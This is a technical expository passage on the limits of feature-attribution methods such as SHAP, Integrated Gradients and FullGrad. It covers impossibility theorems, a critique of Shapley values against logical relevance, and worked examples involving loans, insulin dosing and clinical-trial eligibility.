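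One drawback is that bias scores depend on how the network computes its function. For $t > -1.5$, the network $\max(0, 2t + 3) - 2$ has the same output as $2t + 1$, but its bias scores are 3 and $-2$ rather than 1. A large network also has far too many biases for a person to read. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine the scores into a single picture, called FullGrad. They point out that FullGrad is itself a saliency map, so it cannot have both properties.

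FullGrad still did well in their tests. Blacking out the pixels it scored lowest in ImageNet photographs changed the network's output less than doing the same with four other methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. FullGrad uses absolute values when combining scores. A version that kept the signs was better at choosing which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, but did worse on the main tests.

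### One explanation for every set of removed features

LIME and SHAP are removal-based methods, since they switch features off and record what the model returns. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ patterns of kept and removed features. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, treat both the model $f$ and the explanation $g$ as functions of these patterns and define three properties:

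- **Interpretability:** $g$ belongs to a set $G$ of simple functions that the user chose beforehand.
- **Efficiency:** $g$ gives the same output as $f$ at the pattern it explains.
- **Consistency:** the method returns the same $g$ whichever pattern it explains.

They illustrate the problem with a doctor who uses an AI system to treat a diabetic patient. The system recommends 4 units of insulin and explains this with three positive test results, giving A a weight of 1, B a weight of 1 and C a weight of 2. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without C, expecting about 2 units. It recommends 3 units and now gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each. In both explanations the weights add up to the recommended dose, but the first led the doctor to expect the wrong dose without C.

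The theorem is that no method has all three properties for every model. If a method is consistent, it uses the same $g$ for every pattern. If it is also efficient at every pattern, then $g = f$, so $f$ belongs to $G$. The three properties therefore cannot all hold for a model outside $G$.

The product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, with zero as the "off" value, shows the remaining choice. The table compares the model with two linear explanations. One adds up the Shapley scores $(1, 1)$, and the other is the linear function with the smallest average squared error over the four patterns.

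| Features kept | Model | Sum of Shapley scores | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | $-0.5$ |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The Shapley scores are exact for the full and empty inputs but off by 1 in between. The best linear fit is off by 0.5 everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues keep consistency and relax efficiency to what they call *truthfulness*. If $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is kept and $-1$ when it is removed, the model in the table becomes

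$$f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 + \tfrac12 z_1 z_2.$$

The user decides which terms are readable, and a truthful explanation has the correct coefficient for each of them. If only the constant and the single features are readable, the truthful explanation is the best linear fit. The Harmonica algorithm estimates the coefficients from random patterns, with a penalty that pushes small ones to zero. A variant called Harmonica-anchor divides the patterns into groups and fits a separate polynomial to each group, which gives up some consistency as well.

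Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how often an incomplete explanation is wrong. The share of patterns at which $g$ differs from $f$, multiplied by the number of coefficients in which they differ, is at least 1. An explanation that gets only one coefficient wrong is therefore wrong at every pattern, as with the linear fit in the table. The errors may be tiny, however, because the bound applies only to how often they occur.

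In experiments on film reviews, the squared errors in the coefficients of all terms with up to three features totalled 0.174 for the version of Harmonica that uses these terms, 1.390 for SHAP and 5.343 for LIME. The comparison favours Harmonica, because SHAP and LIME have no terms for pairs and triples of features. It is also doubtful that people can read an explanation of this kind, since an image divided into 16 segments has 697 possible terms, although the penalty removes some of them.

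Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, object that the theorem requires someone to specify the interpretable functions separately. The theorem is indeed weak, because it shows little more than that a model outside $G$ differs from every member of $G$ somewhere. Han and colleagues' theorem about neighbourhoods depends on the same fact. The insulin example is more persuasive, because "what if the patient didn't have C?" is a natural question to ask about a list of weights.

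### Shapley scores and logical relevance

The conflict between SHAP and logic is more serious, because SHAP can mislead about the very input it explains. Recall that a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* includes the following classifier with four binary features:

$$\kappa(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 x_2 & \text{if } x_3 = 0, \\ x_1 & \text{if } x_3 = 1 \text{ and } x_4 = 0, \\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3 = 1 \text{ and } x_4 = 1. \end{cases}$$

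We can read it as a rule for approving loans. Two officers each vote yes or no ($x_1$ and $x_2$). Under the normal procedure ($x_3 = 0$), both must vote yes. Under the simplified procedure ($x_3 = 1$), only the first officer's vote counts if $x_4 = 0$, and only the second officer's if $x_4 = 1$.

Suppose both officers vote no, the procedure is simplified, and the second officer's vote counts. The input is $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ and the loan is refused. There are two minimal sets that guarantee the refusal:

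- $\{x_1, x_2\}$, because two no votes mean a refusal under either procedure.
- $\{x_2, x_4\}$, because the second officer's no is enough under the normal procedure, and is the only vote that counts under the simplified one.

The type of procedure, $x_3$, is in neither set, so it is irrelevant. The other three features are relevant. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are

$$\phi = \left(-\tfrac18,\; -\tfrac13,\; \tfrac1{12},\; 0\right).$$

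The irrelevant feature gets a positive score, and the relevant feature $x_4$ gets zero.

The score for $x_3$ is positive because approval is more likely under the simplified procedure. If nothing else is known, learning that the procedure is simplified raises the chance of approval from $\tfrac38$ to $\tfrac12$. The score for $x_4$ is zero because its effects cancel when averaged. Learning $x_4$ raises the chance of approval by $\tfrac18$ if only the first officer's no is known, and lowers it by $\tfrac18$ if only the second officer's no is known. If the simplified procedure is also known, the changes are $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$. In all other cases, learning $x_4$ makes no difference.

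*A Refutation* constructs such classifiers for every even number of features from four upwards, but does not determine how common they are. For ten features, it proves that at least 65,534 of the $2^{1024}$ Boolean functions have both faults, though this lower bound is loose.

### Does SHAP answer a different question?

SHAP's attribution here is consistent with its own rules. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that Shapley values guarantee a zero only for a feature that does not change the output at any input. The type of procedure changes the output for other applicants, for instance when the first officer votes yes, the second votes no and $x_4 = 0$. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero depends on the value function $v(S)$, the quantity whose changes SHAP averages, and that contributions can cancel.

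So SHAP measures how features affect the expected output, not which features guarantee it. That is a good defence of the formula, but not of how people have described it. *A Refutation* quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of using Shapley values to explain predictions, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. In the loan example, whose vote counted and the second officer's no were together enough to settle the refusal, but an applicant who read the scores would conclude that it didn't matter whose vote counted.

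Kumar and colleagues had already criticised Shapley-based importance scores in 2020. Marques-Silva and Huang classify that work as a criticism of practical tools rather than the theory. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists known limitations of such scores, including sensitivity to correlated features and conflicts with intuitive ideas of causal relevance. Switching to the marginal average fixes the earlier copied-feature case but changes nothing in the loan example, where the features are independent.

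Software also introduces errors. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that the SHAP library marked some inputs as relevant even though their connections to the network had zero weight. These inputs never change the output, so their exact scores under the marginal average would be zero.

### Repairing the scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function for the misleading scores and keep Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, explain that an expected output includes the model's behaviour in parts of the input space that are irrelevant to the prediction, so one can change the scores at will by changing the model there.

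Their example is a model with two binary features. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is $1 - 6\alpha$ if $x_2 = 0$ and $1 + 2\alpha$ if $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Yet for any nonzero $\alpha$, the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and $\alpha$ for $x_2$. With $\alpha = 100$, $x_2$ scores 100 for a prediction of 1. Another of their examples shows that the same fault can occur with continuous features and outputs.

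The repaired version replaces the expected output with a yes-or-no test:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This resembles the way game theorists measure voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses. For numerical outputs, the user also sets how much an output can change and still count as the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's resulting score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature model, the scores become $(1, 0)$. In the loan example, they are $\tfrac16$ for the first officer's vote, $\tfrac23$ for the second officer's vote, 0 for the procedure and $\tfrac16$ for the feature that specifies whose vote counts.

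The repair has several drawbacks. The new scores are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature made approval more or less likely. They add up to 1 whatever the size of the prediction. A set of features that secures the prediction in 99.9% of cases gets no more weight than a set that gives no information about it. The scores are also NP-hard to compute even for some classes of Boolean circuits for which ordinary SHAP scores take only polynomial time.

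Two other versions need less computation. In one, Létoffé and colleagues replace the model with a function that returns 1 if the model's output matches the explained prediction and 0 if it doesn't, and then run the ordinary SHAP software. They tried this on six small decision trees from their earlier work, with 112 inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times with the original models and never with the replacements. But this version has no general guarantee, and in the loan example it would only reverse the signs of the original scores.

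Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the yes-or-no test but check it against a sample of inputs. Their tool, nuSHAP, accepts a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction. Features that are irrelevant within the sample always score exactly zero. The weakness is that the sample may omit an input that would refute the guarantee.

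Other repairs followed in 2025. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of database queries, accepts the criticism and proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) concedes that sets which fail the yes-or-no test also carry information. Its new scores include these sets and measure how well each feature rules out inputs that would change the prediction.

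No repair can keep all of the original rules, however. Besides completeness, SHAP obeys additivity, which means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Completeness and additivity already conflict with giving irrelevant features a score of zero. To see this, take two binary features with all four inputs equally likely, and explain the input $(1, 1)$ for three models:

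- $f$ returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 0$.
- $g$ returns 1 only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.
- $h$ returns 1 only when both features are 0.

In all other cases they return 0, so $f = g + h$. For $f$ and $g$, $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees an output of 0, so $x_2$ is irrelevant and must score 0. By additivity, $x_2$ also scores 0 for $h$. Swapping the two features in this argument shows that $x_1$ scores 0 for $h$ as well. But completeness requires the scores for $h$ to add up to the output minus the average, which is $0 - \tfrac14$.

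Any method that is complete and additive in this way, not just Shapley's formula, will therefore sometimes give weight to an irrelevant feature. Giving up additivity is enough to avoid this. Multiplying the repaired scores by the prediction minus the average output makes them complete again, and irrelevant features still score zero.

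## Why complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing

Completeness makes the scores of Integrated Gradients and SHAP look like a fair division of the prediction. However, Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a 2024 PNAS paper that if a complete method also scores each feature of an additive model from that feature's own component, its scores may not help a user work out what happens when a feature changes slightly. The theorem covers every method that meets these two conditions, including future ones.

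### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in feature $j$ would raise the prediction. The user knows the input $x$, the baseline $\mu$, the scores and the model class $\mathcal{F}$, but not which function in the class is the model. The two possible answers correspond to two sets of models:

- $H_0$ contains the models whose output rises with feature $j$ near $x$.
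- $H_1$ contains the models whose output falls.

The same setup works for other questions, as long as the two sets differ in how $f$ behaves when $x_j$ moves within $\delta$ of its current value and the other features stay fixed.

A *test* is a rule $h$ that turns the scores into a probability of answering $H_1$. A user with a firm rule always answers with probability 0 or 1, and one who is torn between the answers can toss a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by two numbers:

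$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

The terms specificity and sensitivity come from medicine, where specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test clears and sensitivity is the share of sick people whom it detects. The theorem uses the worst case over models instead of an average over patients, so specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the model in $H_0$ on which the test does worst, and sensitivity is the same for $H_1$. A perfect test scores 1 on both.

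A user who ignores the scores and answers $H_1$ with probability $q$ has a specificity of $1 - q$ and a sensitivity of $q$. These add up to 1, and the user can choose any $q$ from 0 to 1. So if a test's specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, guessing with some $q$ does at least as well on both. For example, a test with a specificity of 0.9 would have a sensitivity of at most 0.1, and guessing $H_1$ one time in ten does at least as well.

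**Theorem (random guessing).** Under the two assumptions below, every complete and linear attribution method and every test $h$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1.$$

### Linearity and the two assumptions

Linearity concerns additive models. If $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, then

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the baseline distribution of feature $j$ alone. If a model predicts the price of a house by adding a curve for floor area to a curve for age, the score for floor area should depend only on the first curve. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP obey this rule. The conditional version can break it when features are correlated, as in the earlier example where a copied feature got half the credit.

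The first assumption is that the baseline sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{X_j \sim \mu_j}\bigl(|X_j - x_j| > \delta\bigr) > 0.$$

The second is that the model class is rich enough to change a function's values far from $x$ without changing them near $x$. A simple way to do this uses the function

$$b(t) = \max(|t - x_j| - \delta,\, 0),$$

which is zero throughout the neighbourhood and rises with slope 1 on either side of it. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be functions of feature $j$ that show the two behaviours the user wants to tell apart. It is enough for the proof that $\mathcal{F}$ contains $g_0(x_j) - c\,b(x_j)$ and $g_1(x_j) - c\,b(x_j)$ for every number $c$. Bilodeau and colleagues assume more generally that the class can represent piecewise-linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

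### The proof

The idea is to find a model in $H_0$ and a model in $H_1$ that have the same scores.

1. **Use only one feature.** Take a model that depends on feature $j$ alone, $f(x) = f_j(x_j)$. By linearity, the score of any other feature comes from a component that is zero everywhere, and by completeness that score is $0 - 0 = 0$. The other scores therefore contain no clue.
2. **Apply completeness.** The function $f_j$ has one feature and so one score, which must equal the whole difference:

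$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X_j \sim \mu_j}[f_j(X_j)].$$

3. **Fix the model near $x$.** Let $f_j = g - c\,b$, where $g$ is either $g_0$ or $g_1$. Since $b$ is zero in the neighbourhood, $f_j$ equals $g$ there for every $c$.
4. **Tune the model far from $x$.** Let $B$ be the average of $b$ over the baseline, which is positive by the first assumption. The score is then

$$g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g(X_j)] + cB,$$

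   and it takes any value $a$ we like if we choose $c = \bigl(a - g(x_j) + \mathbb{E}[g(X_j)]\bigr)/B$.

5. **Give both models the same score.** Choose one $c$ for $g_0$ and another for $g_1$ so that both scores equal $a$. The test sees identical scores and answers $H_1$ with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1.

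When a model has only one feature, completeness determines the score that SHAP and Integrated Gradients give it. By linearity, these and all other complete and linear methods therefore agree on every additive model. Their shared score compares the prediction with an average over the whole baseline, and the parts of the baseline outside the neighbourhood can shift that average by any amount.

In the fourth step, each hypothesis contains models with every possible score for feature $j$, so the specificity is at most 1 minus the largest value that $h$ takes over these scores, and the sensitivity is at most the smallest value. This implies a stronger result than the theorem, because the sum can reach 1 only if the two values are equal and the test therefore ignores the score. For example, a test might answer that the output falls if the score is negative and rises otherwise. Some rising models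 have negative scores and some falling models have positive ones, so this test's specificity and sensitivity are both 0, compared with 0.5 each for a fair coin.

### One score for rising, falling and flat models

Let $x = 0$, let the baseline be uniform on $(-1, 1)$, and let the radius be 0.2. Then $b(t) = \max(|t| - 0.2, 0)$, and its average is

$$B = \int_{0.2}^{1} (t - 0.2)\, dt = \frac{0.8^2}{2} = 0.32.$$

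To raise the score by 1 we need $c = 1/0.32 = 3.125$. This gives the two models

$$f_{\text{up}}(t) = t - 3.125\,b(t), \qquad f_{\text{down}}(t) = -t - 3.125\,b(t).$$

Both models return 0 at $t = 0$. The terms $t$ and $-t$ average to zero over the baseline, and the other term averages to $-1$, so both models have the score $0 - (-1) = 1$. But when $t$ increases from 0 to 0.1, the first model's output rises by 0.1 and the second's falls by 0.1.

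The two functions are mirror images. Since the baseline is symmetric around 0, reflecting a function from left to right reverses its direction but preserves its average and its value at 0, so no complete method can distinguish the two. The tuning step extends this argument to asymmetric baselines and to behaviours that are not reflections of each other.

Changing the multiple of $b$ produces more examples:

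| Model | Near 0 | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $t - 3.125\,b(t)$ | rises | 1 |
| $-t - 3.125\,b(t)$ | falls | 1 |
| $-3.125\,b(t)$ | flat | 1 |
| $t$ | rises | 0 |
| $0$ | flat | 0 |
| $t + 3.125\,b(t)$ | rises | $-1$ |

So models that behave differently near 0 can share a score, and models that are identical near 0 can have scores of 1, 0 and $-1$. Knowing the prediction would not help the user, because all six models predict 0. Knowing the average prediction would not help either, because by completeness the prediction and the score already determine it.

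These models are simple enough that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of four units can represent any of them exactly, since $t$ is the difference of two ReLU units and $b(t)$ is the sum of two others.

The scores are the same for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients averaged over the uniform baseline. People often use Integrated Gradients with a single reference input instead, which makes the counterexample even simpler. With a baseline of $-1$, the score is $f(0) - f(-1)$, so only one distant value matters. The functions $t$ and $-t - 2.5\,b(t)$ both equal $-1$ at the baseline, and both have a score of 1.

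### Smaller neighbourhoods do not help

Shrinking the neighbourhood does not improve the scores in this theorem, although it usually improves a local approximation such as a tangent. In the example, for a radius $\delta$, the multiple of $b$ that raises the score by 1 is $2/(1-\delta)^2$, which is 3.125 for a radius of 0.2 and about 2.04 for a radius of 0.01. More of the baseline lies outside a smaller neighbourhood, so a gentler change to the model produces the same misleading score.

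The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In the example, it gives the right answer because its value at 0 is 1 for $f_{\text{up}}$ and $-1$ for $f_{\text{down}}$. Bilodeau and colleagues use the gradient as a contrast because it can reveal whether a smooth model varies with a feature in a small enough neighbourhood.

Suppose the user wants to distinguish models that change by at most $\varepsilon\delta/2$ within the neighbourhood from models that change by more than $\varepsilon\delta$ somewhere in it. Suppose also that the slope of every model in the class changes at a rate of at most $M$, so the tangent's error within the neighbourhood is at most $M\delta^2/2$. The size of the gradient is then at most $\varepsilon/2 + M\delta/2$ in the first group and more than $\varepsilon - M\delta/2$ in the second. If $\delta < \varepsilon/(2M)$, the first bound is below $3\varepsilon/4$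 and the second is above it, so the user can always tell the two groups apart by comparing the size of the gradient with $3\varepsilon/4$.

Gradients vanish where the model is flat, and Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by including the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. That added behaviour is a source of error when the question is how small changes to the input affect the output.

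### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks that people use attributions for. The first is *recourse*, where a person wants to know how to change their input to get a better decision. Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant partly on their number of credit accounts, treated as a continuous quantity, and this feature has a positive attribution. The applicant wants to know whether to open another account or close one.

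In Enouen and Liu's restatement of the task, the user has to decide whether the model's average output is higher just above the feature's present value or just below it. For $f_{\text{up}}$, the average is 0.1 over the interval from 0 to 0.2 and $-0.1$ over the interval from $-0.2$ to 0. For $f_{\text{down}}$, these averages are reversed. The two models have identical scores but require opposite advice. By the theorem, no rule for turning complete and linear scores into advice can guarantee better results than random guessing. An applicant who could query the model with one more account and one fewer would not need the scores.

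The second task is to detect *spurious features*, such as a hospital watermark that a diagnostic model should ignore. The user has to distinguish models whose output stays constant when the feature moves within the neighbourhood from models whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$. The constant function 0 is in the first group and the function $t$ is in the second if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.2, but the feature's score is 0 for both. The score is also 0 for steeper lines such as $10t$ and $1000t$, so a watermark can have an arbitrarily large effect and still score 0.

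A large score can also be a false alarm. The output of the model $-3.125\,b(t)$ does not respond to small changes in the feature, yet the feature still gets a score of 1. An auditor who rejects models with a large score for the watermark and accepts those with a score of zero would reject this model and accept $1000t$. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran both tasks on trained networks, where the tests performed close to random guessing.

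### Two everyday readings that fail

The corollaries contradict two common ways of reading a score. One is that a positive score means raising the feature raises the output, and a negative score means raising it lowers the output. This can fail even for a straight line. With the same uniform baseline, $f(t) = t$ has a score of $-0.5$ at $t = -0.5$ because the feature, and therefore the prediction, is below average there, but raising the feature still raises the output.

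For a linear model, a user can correct for this by dividing the score by the feature's distance from its average. The theorem rules out any similar correction for a rich class of models, because $f_{\text{up}}$ and $f_{\text{down}}$ have the same input, baseline and score.

The other reading is that a score of zero means the feature has no effect. To assess it, we need to know which kind of effect is meant. *Null importance* distinguishes three ways a function can be insensitive to a feature. The function can be independent of the feature at all inputs, be independent of it in some neighbourhood of $x$, or have zero slope in the feature at $x$. For differentiable functions, each property implies the next.

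Only the first property guarantees a score of zero from Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP, so a non-zero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. The other inferences are invalid, because the model $-3.125\,b(t)$ has a score of 1 but does not depend on the feature near 0, and the model $t$ has a score of 0 but a slope of 1.

Enouen and Liu illustrate the same point with $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, where both features are uniform on $[-1, 1]$. At $x_1 = \tfrac14$ the SHAP score of $x_1$ is zero because the cosine is at its average value, even though the cosine is also at its steepest there, with a slope of $-2\pi$. To find out whether the model uses $x_1$ at all, they suggest looking at how much the score of $x_1$ varies over many inputs.

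For an additive model such as $f_{\text{up}}$, the whole curve of SHAP scores, which they prefer to a single score, would show whether the output rises or falls near an input. The score of $f_{\text{up}}$ at $t$ is $f_{\text{up}}(t) + 1$, so a plot of the curve shows that the output rises near 0. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the scores at a single input, which are usually all that a loan applicant receives.

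When features interact, even the curve can slope the wrong way. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of $-0.22$ for age, and a 53-year-old has a score of zero. The doctor naturally concludes that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. In one of their examples, the age scores of similar patients do seem to rise with age, but increasing only this patient's age lowers the predicted risk. This happens because age can also affect the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

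The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2$, with independent, mean-zero features, shows how this happens. The SHAP scores are $x_1 + x_1x_2/2$ for the first feature and $x_1x_2/2$ for the second. If $x_2$ stays at $-1.5$, these become $0.25x_1$ and $-0.75x_1$. As $x_1$ increases, the first feature's score rises, but the prediction, $-0.5x_1$, falls because the second feature's score falls by more. A user who plots only the first score misses that larger change.

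### Eligibility criteria for clinical trials

Bilodeau and colleagues take a medical example of the second reading from Trial Pathfinder, a tool for choosing which patients may join a clinical trial. Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that the tool's developers analysed the health records of 61,094 patients with advanced lung cancer. They judged that several common exclusion criteria had little effect on patient risk and that loosening the criteria could double the number of eligible patients.

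The tool computes a Shapley value for each criterion, dividing up the *hazard ratio* among the criteria rather than a model's prediction. The hazard ratio compares the rate of deaths or other bad outcomes under the new treatment with the rate under the alternative, so a lower ratio is better for the new treatment. The developers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on this ratio.

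Strictly speaking, the random-guessing theorem does not cover this case. A trial either applies a criterion or does not, so there is no neighbourhood of small changes in which to hold the model fixed. The reading can still fail, because positive and negative effects can cancel, as in the earlier example of the two loan officers. Suppose a trial has two criteria and the following hazard ratios:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
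|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| both | 0.80 |

Adding A raises the ratio by 0.10 if B is absent and lowers it by 0.10 if B is present. A's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, and so is B's. But dropping A from a trial that applies both criteria would raise the ratio from 0.80 to 0.90, making the treatment look less effective.

A later study of multiple myeloma, *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, adapted the tool and also took a Shapley value close to zero to suggest no significant effect. It considered removing or relaxing a criterion if its Shapley value was at least $-0.01$ and it excluded at least 5% of patients.

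The study also recalculated the hazard ratio for the patients who met the remaining criteria. In one of its two databases, the ratio did not rise for any of the nine trials and fell by 0.12 on average, while the number of eligible patients rose by an average of 47. The estimates are uncertain, and the study used the same records to choose the criteria and to check the choice. Even so, the recalculation is better evidence for dropping a criterion than a Shapley value near zero, because it measures the effect of the change the trial's designers want to make.

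## How much the guessing theorem depends on its assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns complete and linear scores at a single input. It requires a test to work for every model in a rich class, and it assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. Relaxing these conditions can make the scores useful again, though often less useful than one would hope.

### One bad pair of models

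Specificity and sensitivity both depend on the worst model, so one rising model and one falling model with the same score are enough to prove the theorem. A user might reasonably ignore such a pair if it never turns up in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that there are uncountably many such pairs, but this does not make them common, since a line also has uncountably many points and takes up none of the area of a plane.

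Bilodeau and colleagues also defend the worst case by comparing it with classical statistics, where a test at the 5% level must keep false alarms to 5% for every model that satisfies the null hypothesis. The comparison is only half right, because statisticians don't set a similar worst-case requirement for detections. A standard test of whether a coefficient is zero will nearly always miss a coefficient of 0.000001, so its worst-case sensitivity is also 5%, which is no better than guessing by the theorem's measure. Statisticians therefore require reliable detection only for effects above a certain size. A similar restriction doesn't help attributions, because the theorem holds however different the two behaviours are. In the earlier example, the constant function 0 and the line $1000t$ had the same score.

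Their average-case result is a better reply. It concerns explanations of the prediction at $x = 1$ for the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. This class is far too small for the random-guessing theorem to apply, but if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, a complete and linear score still differs in sign from the slope with a probability between 25% and 50%.

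For $n = 2$, the slope at 1 is $2a - 1$, so the output rises if $a > 0.5$. By completeness, the score is

$$\Phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = a\,(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^2]) - (1 - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Suppose the baseline is 0.8 or $-0.8$ with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its average square is 0.64. The score is then $0.36a - 1$, which is positive only if $a > 2.78$. For about 31% of the models, $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, so the output rises but the score is negative.

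The sign of the score is wrong 31% of the time. A user who ignores the score and always answers "falls" is wrong about as often, because the output falls for 69% of these models. Both error rates are below a coin flip's 50%, but the sign detects fewer than one in a hundred of the models whose output rises.

The result is weaker than it looks because the proof assumes that the baseline's mean is zero, which the proposition does not require. If the baseline is the single point 0.8, the average square is still 0.64, but the score becomes $0.36a - 0.2$. Its sign is wrong only when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.56, which has a probability of about 2%.

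More importantly, the result applies only to users who judge by the sign of the score. With the original baseline, a user who knows the model class can solve $\Phi = 0.36a - 1$ for $a$ and work out the slope exactly. Moving the cutoff from 0 to $-0.82$ would also eliminate all wrong answers. The average-case result is therefore evidence against the popular practice of reading scores by their sign, but it doesn't show that the scores lack information about the slope.

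### Would training produce such models?

A ReLU network can represent the counterexamples, but training may never produce one. The function $f_{\text{up}}$ rises until $t = 0.2$ and then falls steeply, and a network is unlikely to learn that shape from steadily rising data. Bilodeau and colleagues grant that the training data or the learning algorithm may add structure that makes attributions more useful than the theory implies. Their main evidence that this structure isn't enough is that attributions perform near-randomly on trained networks.

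Limiting how steep a model can be does not exclude the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still holds for piecewise-linear functions that are *$L$-Lipschitz*, meaning that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. If a rising and a falling model both score zero, multiplying both by 0.01 makes their slopes a hundred times smaller, but one still rises, the other still falls and both still score zero.

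Limiting a model's steepness does not help with recourse, where only the direction matters. It can help with spurious features, because a model must be steep enough to change by $\varepsilon$ within the neighbourhood. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that the conflict between SHAP and logical relevance also persists under such a limit, and gives examples of Lipschitz-continuous regression models whose SHAP scores are misleading.

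Limiting curvature works better. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers attributions that obey completeness, linearity and a further rule called sensitivity. It proves that for smooth enough models, all of them equal Gradient × Input plus a remainder, which vanishes if the model is linear. A version of this for one feature and a single baseline $x'$ follows from Taylor's theorem. If the slope of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $M$, then

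$$\left| f'(x) - \frac{\Phi}{x - x'} \right| \le \frac{M\,|x - x'|}{2}.$$

Dividing the score by the distance from the baseline thus approximates the slope, with an error that grows with both the curvature and the distance. Suppose the input is 0, the baseline is $-1$ and the score is 1. The slope at 0 is then within $M/2$ of 1, so the output must rise as the input increases slightly from 0 if $M$ is below 2. If $M$ is 4, the output may fall, since $t$ and $-t - 2t^2$ both have a score of 1 but their slopes at 0 are 1 and $-1$.

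Users rarely know $M$ for a deep network. ReLU networks generally have no finite $M$, because their slopes jump from one linear piece to the next.

Knowing that the output moves in only one direction can also be enough. Suppose a lender promises that its model is additive and that its output either always rises or always falls with each feature, without revealing which. If the baseline is below the applicant's value, a positive score means that the output rises with the feature, and a negative score means that it falls. This inference fails if baseline values lie on both sides of the applicant's value. For example, the functions $t$ and $-t$ move in opposite directions, but both score zero at 0 with the uniform baseline on $(-1, 1)$.

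### How close the baseline is

The proof changes the model outside the neighbourhood, which affects the score only if some of the baseline lies outside it too. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this a mild requirement. SHAP typically uses the training data as its baseline, so one training example outside the interval is enough. Integrated Gradients often uses an input of all zeros or an all-black image, which is usually far from the input being explained.

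The theorem applies even if only one baseline example is distant, but one such example may do little harm in practice. Let $B$ again be the average distance by which baseline values overshoot the neighbourhood, which was 0.32 in the earlier example. If two models agree inside the neighbourhood and have slopes of at most $L$ outside it, their scores for a single feature differ by at most $2LB$. Suppose 99% of the baseline is inside and the remaining 1% overshoots by 0.1, so $B = 0.001$. With slopes of at most 5, the two models' scores then differ by at most 0.01. When $B is smaller, a model must be steeper outside the neighbourhood for its behaviour there to make the score misleading.

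If the whole baseline is inside the neighbourhood, the score of a one-feature model depends only on local behaviour. With a baseline of $-0.1$ and an input of 0, $f_{\text{up}}$ scores 0.1 and $f_{\text{down}}$ scores $-0.1$, so the signs are correct.

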